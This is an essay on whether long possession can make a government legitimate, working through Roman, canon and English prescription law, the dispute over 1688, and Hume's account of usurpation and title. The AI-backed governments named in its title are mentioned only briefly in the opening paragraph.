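# Can a government become legitimate by lasting? Hume on usurpation, Burke on prescription, and governments kept in power by AI

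## What it means to gain a right through the passage of time

David Hume (1711–1776), the Scottish philosopher and historian, and Edmund Burke (1729–1797), the Irish-born politician and writer, both held that a government that began with no good claim to power can acquire one by lasting. Hume thought that almost every government had begun in usurpation or conquest, and that time and habit later gave it its right to rule. Burke called this prescription, a term from property law, and described it as the most solid title a government can have. Their view conflicts with the common intuition that a wrong does not become a right merely because nobody undid it. Neither man had reason to consider a government that relied on artificial intelligence for its policing, its administration or its control of information. Such a government might last until nobody objected to it and then, perhaps, count as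 rightful on their view. Whether it would depends on what time does for a ruler. The law of land is a good place to start, because lawyers have argued for some two thousand years about what time does for someone who holds land.

### Having a right to rule, and seeming to have one

Legitimacy is a government's right to rule, and believed legitimacy is its subjects' belief that it has that right. Either can exist without the other. A dynasty whose founder forged a will may have the sincere loyalty of the whole country without having a right to rule. An elected president removed in a coup may still have a right to the office ten years later, when nobody remembers it. Opinion polls measure believed legitimacy at best, and a lack of protest may reflect only fear. An argument from "people have come to accept this government" to "this government has a right to rule" therefore needs a further premise.

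"Why obey any government?" and "why obey this one?" are also separate questions. Someone who thinks life without courts and police would be miserable has a reason for allegiance, Hume's word for the subject's duty to obey. But that reason does not tell him whom to obey when two men claim the same crown, since either could run the courts. To decide, he has to look at each man's title, the ground on which he claims the right to rule. Inheritance, election and a grant from an earlier ruler are familiar titles. A usurper, who takes power without any title (usually from within the country), has none of these on his first day, and neither does a conqueror from outside. If either has a title later, something after that day must have given it to him.

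Time matters mostly in choosing between governments. A new government can keep the peace just as well as an old one, so the general usefulness of government is no reason to prefer the older one.

### How property law lets time create a right

Prescription means gaining a legal or political right through long, uninterrupted possession. The Romans had a form of it for ownership, called *usucapio*, or taking by use. *The Four Commentaries of Gaius* (translated 1932), a law textbook of the second century AD, gives the periods as one year for movable goods and two for land and houses, and traces them to the Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest code. The rule typically benefited someone who had received a thing from a person he honestly but wrongly believed to be its owner. Gaius thought that ownership should not stay uncertain for long, and that a year or two gave an owner enough time to look for his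 property.

The emperor Justinian thought those periods too short, and in the sixth century *The Institutes of Justinian* raised them to three years for movables and, for land, to ten years if both parties lived in the same province and twenty if they did not. The possessor still needed good faith, meaning a sincere belief that the thing was rightfully his, and a lawful ground such as a sale or a gift. The rule still excluded anything stolen or seized by violence, even if a later buyer knew nothing about the theft or seizure, unless the thing had first come back under its real owner's power.

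If we apply Roman property principles to a kingdom, a conqueror who took it by violence never gains a right to it, and neither does his blameless great-grandson. Anyone who defends old conquests by analogy with property therefore has to drop or weaken a condition that the Romans thought basic.

Roman law had one exception that fits rulers better. Gaius describes an old rule that let a person take goods from a dead man's estate before the heir had taken possession, knowing they were not his, and own them after a year. Gaius calls this thoroughly dishonourable, but explains that the ancients wanted somebody in place quickly to perform the sacred rites and answer the dead man's creditors. The public need to fill a position thus outweighed the bad faith of the person who filled it, until the senate under the emperor Hadrian let heirs recover the property.

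The medieval Church had a stricter rule on good faith than Roman law, which required the holder to be honest only at the start. Canon 41 of the Fourth Lateran Council of 1215, printed in English in the Medieval Sourcebook, declares every prescription invalid without good faith, in civil as well as church law, and adds that the holder must at no time know that the thing belongs to another. Canon 50, on marriages between close relatives, went further and held that the passing of years makes a sin worse. On this view, each day that a man knowingly keeps a stolen thing adds to the wrong, because he withholds it from its owner for another day.

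The requirement of good faith was milder in court than it looks. *Bona fides presumitur in classical Canon Law* explains that church lawyers presumed a possessor who had gone thirty years without a challenge did not know of another's claim, and the claimant had to prove otherwise. The Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* still requires good faith throughout the period, and it lists things that no length of time can alter, including rights and obligations under divine law.

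English lawyers cared more about how possession had begun than about the possessor's good faith. *On Edmund Burke's Doctrine of Prescription* (Lucas, 1968) collects the older authorities, who asked for a "lawful beginning" or a reasonable cause, and the legal historian F. W. Maitland found that they paid little attention to good faith. From Tudor times to the early nineteenth century, the leading writers held that prescription could give someone a right over another person's land, such as the use of a footpath, but not the land itself. An intruder could still end up secure in the land, because statutes of limitation stopped the old owner from suing. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century commentator on English law, advised litigants to plead prescription only when they had nothing better to plead.

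Footpaths rarely come with a deed, so English law developed ways to presume that the right had been granted. *Peak practice*, by Bhatia, explains that a claimant at common law relied on a presumed grant from before 1189, the official start of legal memory. Proving use that far back was often hopeless, so judges began to presume instead that a more recent owner had granted the right in a document that had since gone missing. Lucas dates the firm establishment of this "lost grant" to the later eighteenth century, and notes that an opponent could at first rebut the presumption, which became conclusive only in the early nineteenth. The device is still in use. In a right-of-way case published by The National Archives, a tribunal openly described the grant as fictional and said it required 20 years' use.

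The judges did not want to admit that time alone had made the right, so they invented a document that everyone suspects never existed. An English law report that Lucas quotes takes its reasoning from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who argued that things happen in time but time does not cause them. The possessor's claim rests instead on a presumption that nobody could have held a thing so long without challenge if his holding it had wronged someone. That inference is fair when the injured party could have complained, but the lack of a complaint is very weak evidence when he could not.

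Modern English courts are franker about this. In *Regina v Oxfordshire County Council and Another, Ex parte Sunningwell Parish Council* (1999), a House of Lords case, villagers had used church land for recreation for 20 years. An inspector had advised against registering it as a village green because the villagers had not believed the right belonged to them alone. The Lords ruled that belief did not matter. Use had to be without force, secrecy or permission, and the landowners' tolerance did not defeat the claim. A 2003 judgment of the Lords, available on BAILII, states that the question in any case of prescription is whether someone who lacks a right has gained one by use.

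Adverse possession applies similar thinking to land. It lets a person who occupies land without permission for long enough become its owner, in many places even if he always knew it was not his. England has made this harder. Under a 2002 Act, an occupier of registered land may apply for ownership after ten years, but if the owner objects, the occupier must meet one of three extra conditions. The UK Supreme Court case *Brown v Ridley* (2025) concerned the condition for neighbours who have reasonably believed for at least ten years that a strip along an uncertain boundary was theirs. A previous owner of the Ridleys' plot in County Durham had put the fence and hedge in the wrong place, and the Ridleys later used the strip as part of the site for a house. Their reasonable belief ended around February 2018, but they did not apply until December 2019. The court held that the ten years of reasonable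 belief could fall at any point within the period of possession. English law therefore again requires good faith in disputes of this type, but its rule is weaker than the Lateran Council's, since an occupier who learns the truth after those ten years can still claim the land.

### One field, held for twenty years

Possession must usually be open, peaceful, uninterrupted, unchallenged and without the owner's permission. Some legal systems also require good faith, and some require a just title, meaning a transaction, such as a sale, that would have transferred ownership if the seller had been the owner.

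Suppose Carter owns a field, and Mason buys it from a man he sincerely believes is the owner. Mason fences and ploughs it in full view of the road for twenty years. Carter lives in the next village and does nothing. Then he finds his deed and wants the field back. Under Justinian's rules, Carter lost his claim after ten years. Canon law also bars the claim, provided that Mason never learned the truth. So does English law if the land is unregistered, because an owner's claim to such land normally lapses after twelve years.

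- Mason took the field with a gang of armed men. Roman law gives him nothing, and gives nothing to an honest buyer from him either. Carter's twenty years of silence also look different, because he may have been afraid.

- Mason never appears on the field but quarries stone from a tunnel beneath it. Carter had nothing to object to, so his failure to object shows neither consent nor neglect.

- Carter gave Mason leave to farm there. Mason is now a tenant or a guest, and he could stay for a century without gaining anything. Every year of permission confirms that the field is Carter's.

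- Carter turns Mason out in year eight and Mason returns in year twelve. He has two spells of eight years, neither long enough, and the law does not add them together.

- Carter writes an angry letter every spring but never sues. Systems differ on how much protest it takes. Justinian spoke of "unquestioned" possession, whereas English law on the ownership of land generally wants a lawsuit, and letters alone do not stop the clock.

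- Mason knew from the first day that the field was Carter's. Roman and canon law both refuse him. Some modern codes charge him extra time instead: Japan asks twenty years of a knowing possessor and ten of an honest one.

- Mason buys honestly but learns the truth in year five. Roman law does not mind, because he began well. Canon law rejects his claim.

- Mason moved in without violence while the field lay empty, knowing it was not his, and his daughter inherits it in complete ignorance. Under Justinian her father's bad start defeats her. A stranger who had bought the field from him in equal ignorance could have acquired it.

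- Mason holds a free man, whom he honestly believes to be his slave. Roman law never lets him become the owner, however long he waits.

The last two cases matter most for politics. A dynasty passes power to heirs who did nothing wrong themselves, and people can dispute whether those heirs are in the daughter's position or the stranger's. A kingdom consists of people as well as land, so a defender of political prescription has to explain why a kingdom is more like the field than like the free man.

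Burke extended prescription from land to governments, and others have tried to apply it to territory disputed between states. Mason and Carter live under a law that neither of them made, which fixes the number of years, and a third party judges their dispute. But no statute fixes how long a usurper's government must last, and the usurper usually appoints the judges before whom a rival would have to sue. So the defender of an old government cannot simply cite the rule about land, and has to explain how the passage of time gave that government a right to rule.

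### Four things time might do for a ruler

If a general seizes a throne and his family keeps it for eighty years, those years might improve the family's position in at least four ways. This report calls them *belief*, *evidence*, *extinction* and *reliance*.

The most obvious thing that time changes is *belief*. Children grow up with the general's face on the coins, and the grandparents who doubted his right to rule die. In time most people sincerely think that the family has a right to rule. Lucas finds this in Hume, for whom long possession is the psychological basis of the people's later consent and also gives the prince a title that does not depend on their choice. The claim that time changes belief is causal, and one could check it by asking people. By itself, this belief gives the family only believed legitimacy, and it does so whether it comes from habit, schooling or censorship.

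*Evidence* concerns how well the institution works. A monarchy that has survived famines, wars and a couple of foolish kings has passed tests that a new constitution has not yet faced, and that is some reason to trust it. The lost grant also treats time as evidence, but of a lawful origin, whereas evidence of performance can support an institution however bad its origin was. This evidence is weaker where survival has some other explanation, such as a large army. It also supports institutions more than people, since eighty good years of monarchy give little reason why the general's grandson should be the monarch.

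*Extinction* removes rival claims. The old king dies in exile, his line fails or his heirs stop pressing their claim, and the papers burn, until nobody has a better claim than the current holder. Lord Kames, a Scottish judge and contemporary of Hume's, wrote (in a passage Lucas cites) that when the relation of property "wears out of memory, it is dissolved". Robert Filmer, the seventeenth-century defender of absolute monarchy, allowed something like this when he granted that prescription was good against everyone except the true owner, so that subjects should obey a usurper until the legitimate ruler turned up. But extinction only removes an objection to the holder's rule, and does not by itself explain why anyone should obey the family that is left. And if the people themselves had a claim against the general, that claim does not die out as a royal line does.

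*Reliance* concerns the harm of going back. People have married, lent money, bought land and taken oaths of office under the general's laws. Restoring the old line would throw all of that into doubt and might start a war. Gaius's worry about uncertain ownership is a concern about reliance, and so is Kames's view that the law should respect a long possessor's attachment to his property because this does the greatest good with the least hurt. Reliance can build up in a decade, well before belief has settled or rivals have died. It is a strong reason against sudden upheaval but a much weaker one against gradual reform, and it mainly protects the expectations of the subjects.

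The four develop at different rates, and a government can have some without the others. If the general's family rules through secret police, people may rely on it completely and every rival may be dead, but nobody can tell what people really believe, and the family's survival is poor evidence that it governs well. Or the family may govern well and be popular while an exiled heir with a good hereditary claim is still raising troops abroad, as was roughly the case in Britain in 1745.

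### The quarrel over 1688

James II, a Catholic, inherited the crowns of England and Scotland in 1685. In November 1688 his Dutch son-in-law, William of Orange, landed with an army at the invitation of a group of leading Englishmen, and James fled to France. Early in 1689 a Convention, an assembly much like a parliament but not summoned by a king, declared the English throne vacant and gave it to William and his wife Mary. An Act of 1701 passed over dozens of Catholics with better hereditary claims to settle the succession on the Protestant house of Hanover, which came to the throne in 1714. James's son and grandson continued to claim the crown from exile, and their supporters, the Jacobites, rebelled in 1715 and 1745. Two theories dominated the argument over who should rule. According to divine right, God gives the crown to a family by descent, and no parliament can take it away. According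 to the theory of an original contract, which many Whigs favoured, the people had set up kings on conditions, and James had forfeited the throne by breaking them. Both theories based a ruler's right on how it began, and neither required that the time since then count towards it.

Writers did argue from the passage of time, and they tended to do so in ways that suited their own side. Lucas gives many examples. In the 1640s Philip Hunton, who wrote for the parliamentary side, accepted monarchy by prescription because he thought long usage implied popular consent. Thomas Hobbes rejected the argument because it implied an authority that the sovereign did not control. Filmer preferred divine right because it never expired, whereas a newer prescription could displace an older one. After 1688 William Higden defended allegiance to the new rulers solely on the ground that they held power, which suggested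 that a new period of prescription had begun. Tories such as Charles Leslie and Henry Gandy denied that the passage of time could ever take away a king's right. The same split had appeared in the fifteenth century, when the Lancastrians, who held the crown, argued from prescription and their Yorkist rivals rejected the argument.

Hume published his essay "Of the Original Contract" in 1748, sixty years after the Glorious Revolution and only two years after the last Jacobite army lost at Culloden. By the time Burke wrote his *Reflections on the Revolution in France* in 1790, the only man left in the exiled Stuart male line was a childless cardinal in Italy.

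## Hume's claim that almost every government began in force

Both theories in the quarrel over 1688 traced a ruler's right to a respectable beginning. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, denied that many governments had one. He dealt with divine right in a paragraph: if God's providence stands behind every power on earth, it stands behind usurpers and pirates too, and a king can claim no special sacredness from it. The original contract took up most of the essay. His case against it comes down to three steps, though he did not number them himself:

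1. Almost every government that exists, or that history records, began in usurpation or conquest, without the fair consent of its people.
2. The subjects of such governments nonetheless owe them allegiance.
3. So consent at the founding cannot be the only source of a government's right to rule.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that a government has a right to rule whenever its subjects owe it allegiance. This is reasonable if allegiance means a duty to the government itself. A villager may have a duty not to provoke a warlord who would burn the village, but he owes that duty to his neighbours, and it gives the warlord no rights.

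One government that began in force and deserves obedience would be enough to show that legitimacy doesn't require consent at the founding. Hume's claim that almost every government began in force makes that requirement harder to defend, because anyone who insists on it must conclude that almost no government in history has deserved obedience.

### The historical evidence

Hume agrees with the contract theorists about the first governments. Men are nearly equal in bodily strength, so before there were armies no man could have forced a multitude to obey him, and people must have followed the first chieftains because they saw some advantage in it. But he thinks a thousand later changes of government have wiped out whatever authority this original agreement had. To hold today, the agreement would also have to bind the remotest descendants of the people who made it, and republican writers themselves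 deny that it can. The American philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, also denies this, because one person can consent for another only if the other has authorised him to, and nobody can authorise his ancestors.

On the governments that history does record, Hume mostly poses a challenge rather than surveying cases. He asks where anyone can find a mutual agreement as kingdoms grow into empires, empires break up, and tribes migrate and plant colonies. A marriage or a will may give a nation a foreign ruler without bloodshed, but he says the people are then handed over like a dowry. He also dismisses elections of a new ruler, describing them as either a deal among a few great men or a mob following a ringleader whom hardly any of them know.

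Hume then argues that most people had no say even in the two cases that seem to favor his opponents, the settlement of 1689 and Athenian democracy. In 1689 the Convention changed only the succession, and only in the royal part of the constitution, and "the majority of seven hundred" decided this for nearly ten million people. Hume does not doubt that most of them were content with the result, but they had no choice in the matter, and the new government punished anyone who refused to submit. Athens was the most extensive democracy he knew of, but he finds that, counting women, slaves and resident foreigners, fewer than a tenth of the people who had to obey an Athenian law ever voted for it. The Athenians also claimed their islands and overseas possessions by right of conquest.

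Hume adds that two English kings, Henry IV and Henry VII, had no real title to the throne except Parliament's choice, yet neither would admit it for fear of weakening his authority. If consent were the only true foundation of government, a king who had something like it would presumably have boasted of it.

This evidence is strong against anyone who thinks that each subject must consent for himself. It is weaker against someone who thinks that a majority, or an assembly of representatives, can consent for everyone else, since Hume mocks that idea more than he refutes it. He also wrote some forty years before elected conventions in the American states ratified a constitution. His "almost" allows for such cases, but his argument about how few people in Athens could vote would still count against this one, because the American voters included no slaves and hardly any women.

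### How a small party holds down a large one

If most governments began in force, the conquerors must have overcome people who vastly outnumbered them. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, Hume finds nothing in politics more surprising than how easily the few govern the many, given that the governed always have the greater force.

Hume's explanation in the essay on the contract is about information. An "artful and bold man" at the head of an army or a faction can master a people a hundred times more numerous than his followers. He prevents open communication, so his enemies cannot learn how many they are, and he gives them no time to assemble. His own men may all wish for his fall, but none of them knows that the others do, and Hume calls this ignorance the sole cause of the leader's security.

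Suppose a usurper has a thousand soldiers, each of whom would join a mutiny of fifty men but would not start one alone. If they could talk freely, they would learn that the others were also willing, and would soon overthrow him. Because they can't, each soldier sees 999 comrades who appear loyal and stays at his post.

This seems to conflict with the essay on first principles, where Hume says that even the most despotic emperor must lead his guards by their opinion, and that fear alone cannot found a government. But Hume also says there that a tyrant's power, beyond his own physical strength, depends either on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others", which partly reconciles the two. A usurper may therefore survive, at least for a while, with almost no sincere supporters, as long as everyone expects everyone else to obey.

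### Staying in a country and consenting to its government

A contract theorist can stop relying on consent at the founding and say instead that each subject gives his own tacit consent by living in a country he could leave. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher behind the best-known version of the contract theory, thought that even travelling on a country's highways counted as tacit consent.

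Hume replies that a man can consent by his conduct only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice. Most people believe they were born owing obedience to a particular prince or form of government, so it is absurd to read into their conduct a choice they would deny making. In *Of the source of allegiance*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume considers a rebel who takes up arms on the day he comes of age. The rebel could not have bound himself as a child, and his first act as an adult shows that he had no intention of doing so. If allegiance rested on tacit consent, he would have an excellent defence, but no rebel has ever pleaded it, and the law would punish him anyway.

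Most people also cannot realistically leave their country. A poor peasant or artisan speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. To say that he freely chooses to stay, Hume writes, is like saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on the ship, when others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left. Some rulers have even banned leaving, as the old Muscovites did by forbidding travel on pain of death. The person who comes closest to giving real tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its laws, yet governments rely less on his loyalty than on that of native-born subjects, who did not choose their country.

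An obvious answer to the ship example is to make leaving easier, but Simmons doubts that any scheme of this kind would turn residence into consent. Supporters of the idea can point to Plato's *Crito*, where the laws of Athens tell Socrates that any citizen who dislikes them may take his property and go, and to the philosopher Joseph Tussman, who argued that an unpleasant alternative does not make a choice involuntary. Simmons accepts that silence can count as consent if people face a clear choice, have a definite period in which to object, can object by some reasonable means, and will not suffer terribly for objecting. A state could arrange the choice and the period, and it could pay the fares of the poor. But people could not take their home, family and friends with them, and those are usually what they value most. Simmons leaves it to consent theorists to show that such a scheme could work.

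The ship example also supports Hume in a way he does not mention. The kidnapped passenger probably should follow the captain's orders in a storm. If so, the reason is that somebody has to steer, and it does not matter whether he agreed to come aboard.

Hume's other main example is a usurper who banishes the lawful royal family and rules for "ten or a dozen years". He keeps his troops so well disciplined that nobody rebels or even murmurs, though the people hate what he did. Then the old prince returns with an army raised abroad, and the people receive him with joy. Hume argues that their welcome cannot be what makes him king, because they welcome him in the belief that he is already their king by birth. Tacit consent cannot explain his title either, since the people live under his rule exactly as they lived under the usurper's. If living under a ruler counted as consent, the usurper would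 have had it too, and would have been as rightful as the prince.

The example relies partly on the people's hatred of the usurper, which is weaker evidence that they did not consent. Simmons criticises a related argument, which he traces to Hume, that outlaws and spies live in a country without consenting to its government. He replies that consent is an act and disapproval is an attitude, so a person can consent to a government while disapproving of it. A tenant who signs a lease with a landlord he detests still owes the rent. But the usurper's subjects signed nothing and stayed because they had to, so the example does not need their hatred to show that they did not consent.

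### What a promise would add

Hume thinks that even if everyone had promised to obey, the promise would not explain why they should. He divides moral duties into two kinds. The first kind comes from instinct. We love our children, feel grateful to people who help us and pity the unfortunate before we think about whether it is useful. The second kind includes leaving other people's property alone, keeping promises and obeying magistrates. Nobody does these by a similar instinct, and we come to regard them as duties when we see that society could not survive without them.

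Hume says we should obey the government because society could not survive otherwise. The contract theorist says we should obey because we gave our word, but then has to explain why we should keep it. The only good answer is that people could not trade or cooperate if promises meant nothing. That answer also appeals to the needs of society, so the contract theorist could have used it to justify obedience in the first place.

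The *Treatise* adds that the two duties meet different needs. People keep promises to build trust in private dealings and obey magistrates to preserve order, so a large society would need a government even if no one had ever heard of promises. Hume allows that people may have first obeyed because they had promised to, but thinks the duty soon became binding independently of any promise. He also limits the duty in *Of the measures of allegiance*, where he holds that we obey for the sake of security and protection, and that we may resist once a ruler's oppression becomes intolerable. He thus agrees with the contract theorists that subjects may resist tyrants, without accepting their premise that the duty to obey rests on a promise.

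William Edmundson (2025), in *Hume's Critique*, restates the argument in much the same way, saying that appealing to promises is needlessly indirect when the necessity of government can justify it directly. I think the argument proves less than this. Society needs marriage, or something like it, but that does not make a man a husband if he has not taken the vows. Similarly, the needs of society might explain why promises bind, but a particular person might still have to promise before he is bound to a particular government.

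Hume still values consent. He calls it the "best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists, and claims only that it has seldom existed, so there must be some other foundation as well. Some people say that founders should obtain as much consent as circumstances permit. Hume answers that this supports his own view, because circumstances hardly ever permit any. A founding is the worst time to look for consent, because soldiers or schemers usually decide the outcome of a revolution, whereas a settled government often consults its people's wishes. But if consent is the best foundation, a settled government that could ask its people and never does is choosing to rely on a worse one, an awkward consequence that Hume does not pursue.

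### The anarchist who accepts the history

Hume's argument depends mostly on the premise that subjects owe allegiance to governments founded by force, which he does little to defend in his historical passages. Philosophical anarchists reject this premise. They hold that existing governments generally have no right to their subjects' obedience, though they need not want to overthrow those governments. Simmons, the best-known modern example, accepts that original contracts are rare at best and that hardly anyone has tacitly consented. He concludes that most people owe their governments no allegiance and that most governments lack legitimacy.

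He does not object to how governments began. He thinks it would be foolish to call a perfect government illegitimate merely because no contract had set it up. His complaint is that nothing since then has bound most of its present subjects to it, and he reaches this by going through the ways in which something might have:

- **Consent** binds very few people. Naturalised citizens, who have actually sworn an oath, are his main example.

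- **Fair play** is the principle that people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme must do their share. Simmons distinguishes accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. If a mad doctor kidnaps you and injects you with a drug that makes you cleverer, you have benefited but accepted nothing. He thinks the principle would bind people only in states very different from existing ones.

- **Gratitude** requires some special effort or sacrifice by the benefactor, and taxpayers fund most of what a government gives them. Even a real debt of gratitude would not have to take the form of obeying every law.

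- **A duty to support just institutions** applies to just governments everywhere, so it does not tie a Dane to Denmark in particular.

- **The general good**, which is close to Hume's own ground, favours obedience only when obedience does more good than the alternatives. Simmons reads Hume as assuming that disobedience nearly always does great harm. On that reading "obey" is a useful rule of thumb, and a person may drop it when it plainly does not serve the general good.

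Simmons's position has milder practical results than the word "anarchist" suggests. Murder would be wrong even if no law forbade it, and it is dangerous to drive on the wrong side of the road whoever made the rule. People also have good reason to support a just government, whether or not it is their own. But a tourist has the same reasons, and Simmons denies that a citizen has any special duty beyond them. Thomas Senor replied in *What If There Are No Political Obligations?* that the consequences are more startling than Simmons realises.

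Hume never met this opponent, but he did answer anyone whose theory would condemn most governments. He says that in questions of morals there is "really no other standard" than general opinion, so a theory that contradicts the practice of all nations and all ages must be wrong. He had put this even more strongly in the *Treatise*, where he calls people's opinions on the subject "in a great measure, infallible". His reason is that we call a character virtuous or vicious because of the pleasure or pain we feel in contemplating it, and nobody can be mistaken about what he feels. Hume concludes that there is certainly a duty to submit to government "because every one thinks so".

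Nearly everyone denies having promised to obey the government. This is good evidence on the narrower question of whether they did promise, because people would probably know if they had. It counts against contract theorists who say that people have consented, but not against anarchists, who agree that they have not.

People may not owe obedience just because they feel that they do. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, gives the example of a brainwashed political prisoner who ends up feeling every obligation his tormentors wanted him to feel. If such feelings were enough, a state could make itself legitimate by misleading its subjects. Hume himself supplies some evidence for this objection. He observes in the *Treatise* that rulers have an obvious interest in teaching loyalty, and that "education, and the artifice of politicians" make rebellion seem guiltier than it otherwise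 would. He does not explain why people's opinion should settle whether their rulers deserve obedience when the rulers helped to produce that opinion.

Paul Sagar, in *The State Without Sovereignty*, gives Hume a better defence. Critics complain that Hume describes why people obey without showing that they should, and that he attacks a crude popular version of Locke. Sagar answers that Hume was trying to change what philosophers expect from a theory of political obligation. Locke's theory depended on God, who made men equal and approved consent as the way to give one authority over another. Hume wanted an entirely secular account, and he built it from people's interests and how they come to see themselves as bound to obey. On this reading, Simmons is asking for a kind of justification that Hume does not think philosophy can provide.

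Even so, Hume's appeal to common opinion may now favour the theory he used it to refute. He admits that Britain was an exception to the general opinion of mankind in his own day. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, bases the authority of government on the will of the people, and a great many people in other countries now believe something similar.

So the reply from common opinion does not answer the anarchist's point. Hume's argument from the needs of society does better, because it gives people a strong reason to comply with most governments, including those that began in force. Simmons can accept nearly all of that, but he denies that it makes people owe allegiance to one government rather than another. Hume's own example of the usurper makes this objection hard for Hume to answer. The usurper kept perfect order for a dozen years, yet Hume plainly thinks the prince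 had something the usurper lacked. Neither consent nor usefulness explains the difference, so Hume has to explain it another way, and he appeals mainly to how long a family has ruled.

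## How time gives a ruler a title in Hume, and when it fails

The prince in Hume's example had a better title than the usurper, although the usurper kept order just as well and neither man had his subjects' consent. In *Of the objects of allegiance*, a section of the *Treatise* published in 1740, Hume explains such differences by separating why we obey from whom we obey. People obey government because they need one, and which one they obey depends mostly on which they are used to. In Hume's words, interest "gives the general instinct" and custom "gives the particular direction".

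### Why subjects should not pick the most useful ruler

Hume argues that people should obey government because it is useful, and that for the same reason they should not choose their ruler by judging which claimant would be most useful. Private interests differ from person to person, and people disagree just as bitterly about the public interest, even though it is the same for everyone. If each subject backed the claimant he judged best, they would end up fighting one another and lose the peace that made a government worth having.

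Suppose two brothers claim a throne, and half the country thinks the younger one is wiser. The rule that the elder inherits will sometimes put a fool in charge, but people can apply it without first agreeing on which brother is wiser.

Hume says property works the same way. Society needs possessions to be secure, but a court that gave Carter's field to whoever would farm it best would have to hear a new case every time a better farmer turned up. Courts follow general rules instead. Hume admits that the considerations behind such rules can look frivolous, but he doesn't think this weakens the rules, because their force comes entirely from the need for order and the considerations only determine which rules are adopted.

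Subjects of the earliest governments knew whom to obey because the promise that set up each government also named its ruler. Once government has lasted a long time, people forget about promises and suppose that they were born to obey, so they need another way to tell who their ruler is.

### The five sources of title

Hume lists five things that can do this: long possession, present possession, conquest, succession and positive law.

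*Long possession* means that one form of government or one line of princes has held power for a long time. Hume lists it first because it supports nearly all established governments, whose original titles were usually "worse than doubtful and uncertain". After people have obeyed one family for generations, their general readiness to feel loyal becomes loyalty to that family.

Where no government has lasted long, Hume thinks *present possession* gives a ruler title. Private law gives possession less weight, because otherwise thieves could keep whatever they took. Hume sees that the same objection applies to thrones, but thinks the harm of removing a ruler outweighs it. A bailiff can give Carter back his field, but restoring a king usually takes a war. Hume also argues from the Roman emperors, who won and kept power by force, with the senate voting for whomever the army had chosen. He says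 that either most of the known world owed nobody allegiance for many centuries, or the right of the stronger is legitimate when no other title opposes it. He treats the first alternative as absurd, though it is roughly what Simmons would say.

*Conquest* is much like present possession but somewhat stronger, because people associate conquerors with glory and usurpers with treachery. Roman property law held that violence prevented a title from ever arising, but in Hume violence against a foreign sovereign helps a ruler's title. The only reason he gives is that we like to credit rights to people we admire. Neither conquest nor present possession is enough by itself to defeat long possession and positive law, but either can decide between titles that are otherwise equal, and sometimes can make the weaker title prevail.

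Hume uses *succession* here in a narrow sense, for cases where the founder of a new monarchy dies before any custom has settled who should follow him. In an old hereditary monarchy, custom has already fixed the rule, so the son inherits by long possession. When a founder dies, people usually turn to his son. They presume that the father wanted this, they are used to sons inheriting in private families, and the son probably has the most followers. Hume thinks the imagination also plays a part, because we already connect the son with his father's power and find it natural to complete the connection.

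Hume's evidence is that elective monarchies, which have no rule of inheritance, still tend either to choose from the late king's family or to exclude it. Voters who exclude the family know how strongly they will be drawn to it. He also mentions Cyrus, a Persian prince who claimed the throne over his elder brother because he was born after their father became king and his brother was born before. Hume says nobody would have tried the argument if people's minds did not work this way, but he does not say it was a good one.

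*Positive law* means an act of the legislature that settles the form of government or the order of succession. The legislature must have got its authority from one of the other sources, and Hume thinks the law has less force than that source. If a parliament whose authority rested on centuries of custom suddenly replaced the whole constitution, few subjects would feel bound by the change unless it was plainly for the public good. Hume traces the idea of fundamental laws that no sovereign may alter, such as the Salic law, which kept women off the French throne, to this feeling. Nobody can say exactly which laws are fundamental, and he calls the attempt to decide this a work "more of imagination and passion than of reason".

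A ruler who has all the titles at once has a right that Hume calls "sacred and inviolable", unless the public good evidently requires a change. Oddly, his list here includes an original contract and leaves out conquest. When the titles conflict, there may be no answer to who should rule. The emperor Tiberius had a son, Drusus, and an older adopted son, Germanicus. Hume can't see how anyone could have shown which of them should rule if Tiberius had died without naming an heir. He expects soldiers to settle such questions more often than philosophers do. He concludes that rigid loyalty to particular families owes less to reason than to "bigotry and superstition". He therefore gives little support to a strict royalist, even though three of his five sources could favour a king's eldest son.

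### How many years it takes

Hume never fixes a period after which a government becomes rightful. His remarks in the *Treatise* and in the essay on the original contract give these cases:

| Case | Time | Hume's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A new government in general | A century | "Scarce sufficient" to remove all scruples |
| The absolute power of the French kings | Two reigns | Enough; talk of French liberties now sounds extravagant |
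| The house of Lancaster in England | About sixty years | Not enough; supporters of the rival house kept multiplying |
| William III's title | Three successors, about fifty years by 1740 | No longer doubtful |
| The Roman emperors | Nearly fifteen centuries, to the fall of Constantinople | Never more than present possession |

No single length of time fits all these cases. William's title became secure in half the time that Hume calls barely sufficient, but the house of Lancaster failed to secure its title even with slightly more time than William's took.

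Hume partly explains why the time needed varies. We judge lengths of time by comparison, so a man soon feels that a horse or a suit of clothes is his, but a few decades seem short next to the long history of kingdoms. A ruler also needs less time to gain a right to some additional power than to the whole government, because people easily attach the new power to the authority he already has. Hume compares this to accession, the rule by which the owner of a cow also owns her calf.

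The French example is weaker than it looks. Hume does not name the two reigns, but if he meant those of Louis XIV and Louis XV, they had lasted 97 years in total when he published, so the French kings also took about a century to gain their title. William's case fits the theory better, because the revolution replaced the king but kept most of the constitution, and the new royal line was therefore a change within an old system of government.

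The Lancastrians faced a rival family that still had living members and followers. Hume compares those followers with the Jacobites of his own day, who had also held out for about sixty years. He says we blame the Jacobites not merely for staying loyal so long, but because the Stuarts had been justly expelled and lost their title the moment the new settlement began. In his view, James's misconduct ended the Stuart claim at once, and time then built up a title for the family that replaced him.

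Rome shows that the age of an office may do little to give its current holder a title. The office of emperor was very old, but no family kept it for long and no accepted rule decided who came next, so each new emperor had to start again with only his army behind him. This was not inevitable. Augustus seized power by force but won acceptance within his own lifetime. Hume says that people throughout the empire were grateful to him and equally ready to obey the successor named in his will.

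The number of years is therefore only a rough guide to whether subjects have stopped feeling scruples about the government, which is what matters to Hume. His test takes account of circumstances that a fixed period would ignore, such as a living rival or a disputed succession. Anything that removed people's scruples faster would presumably give a ruler his title sooner.

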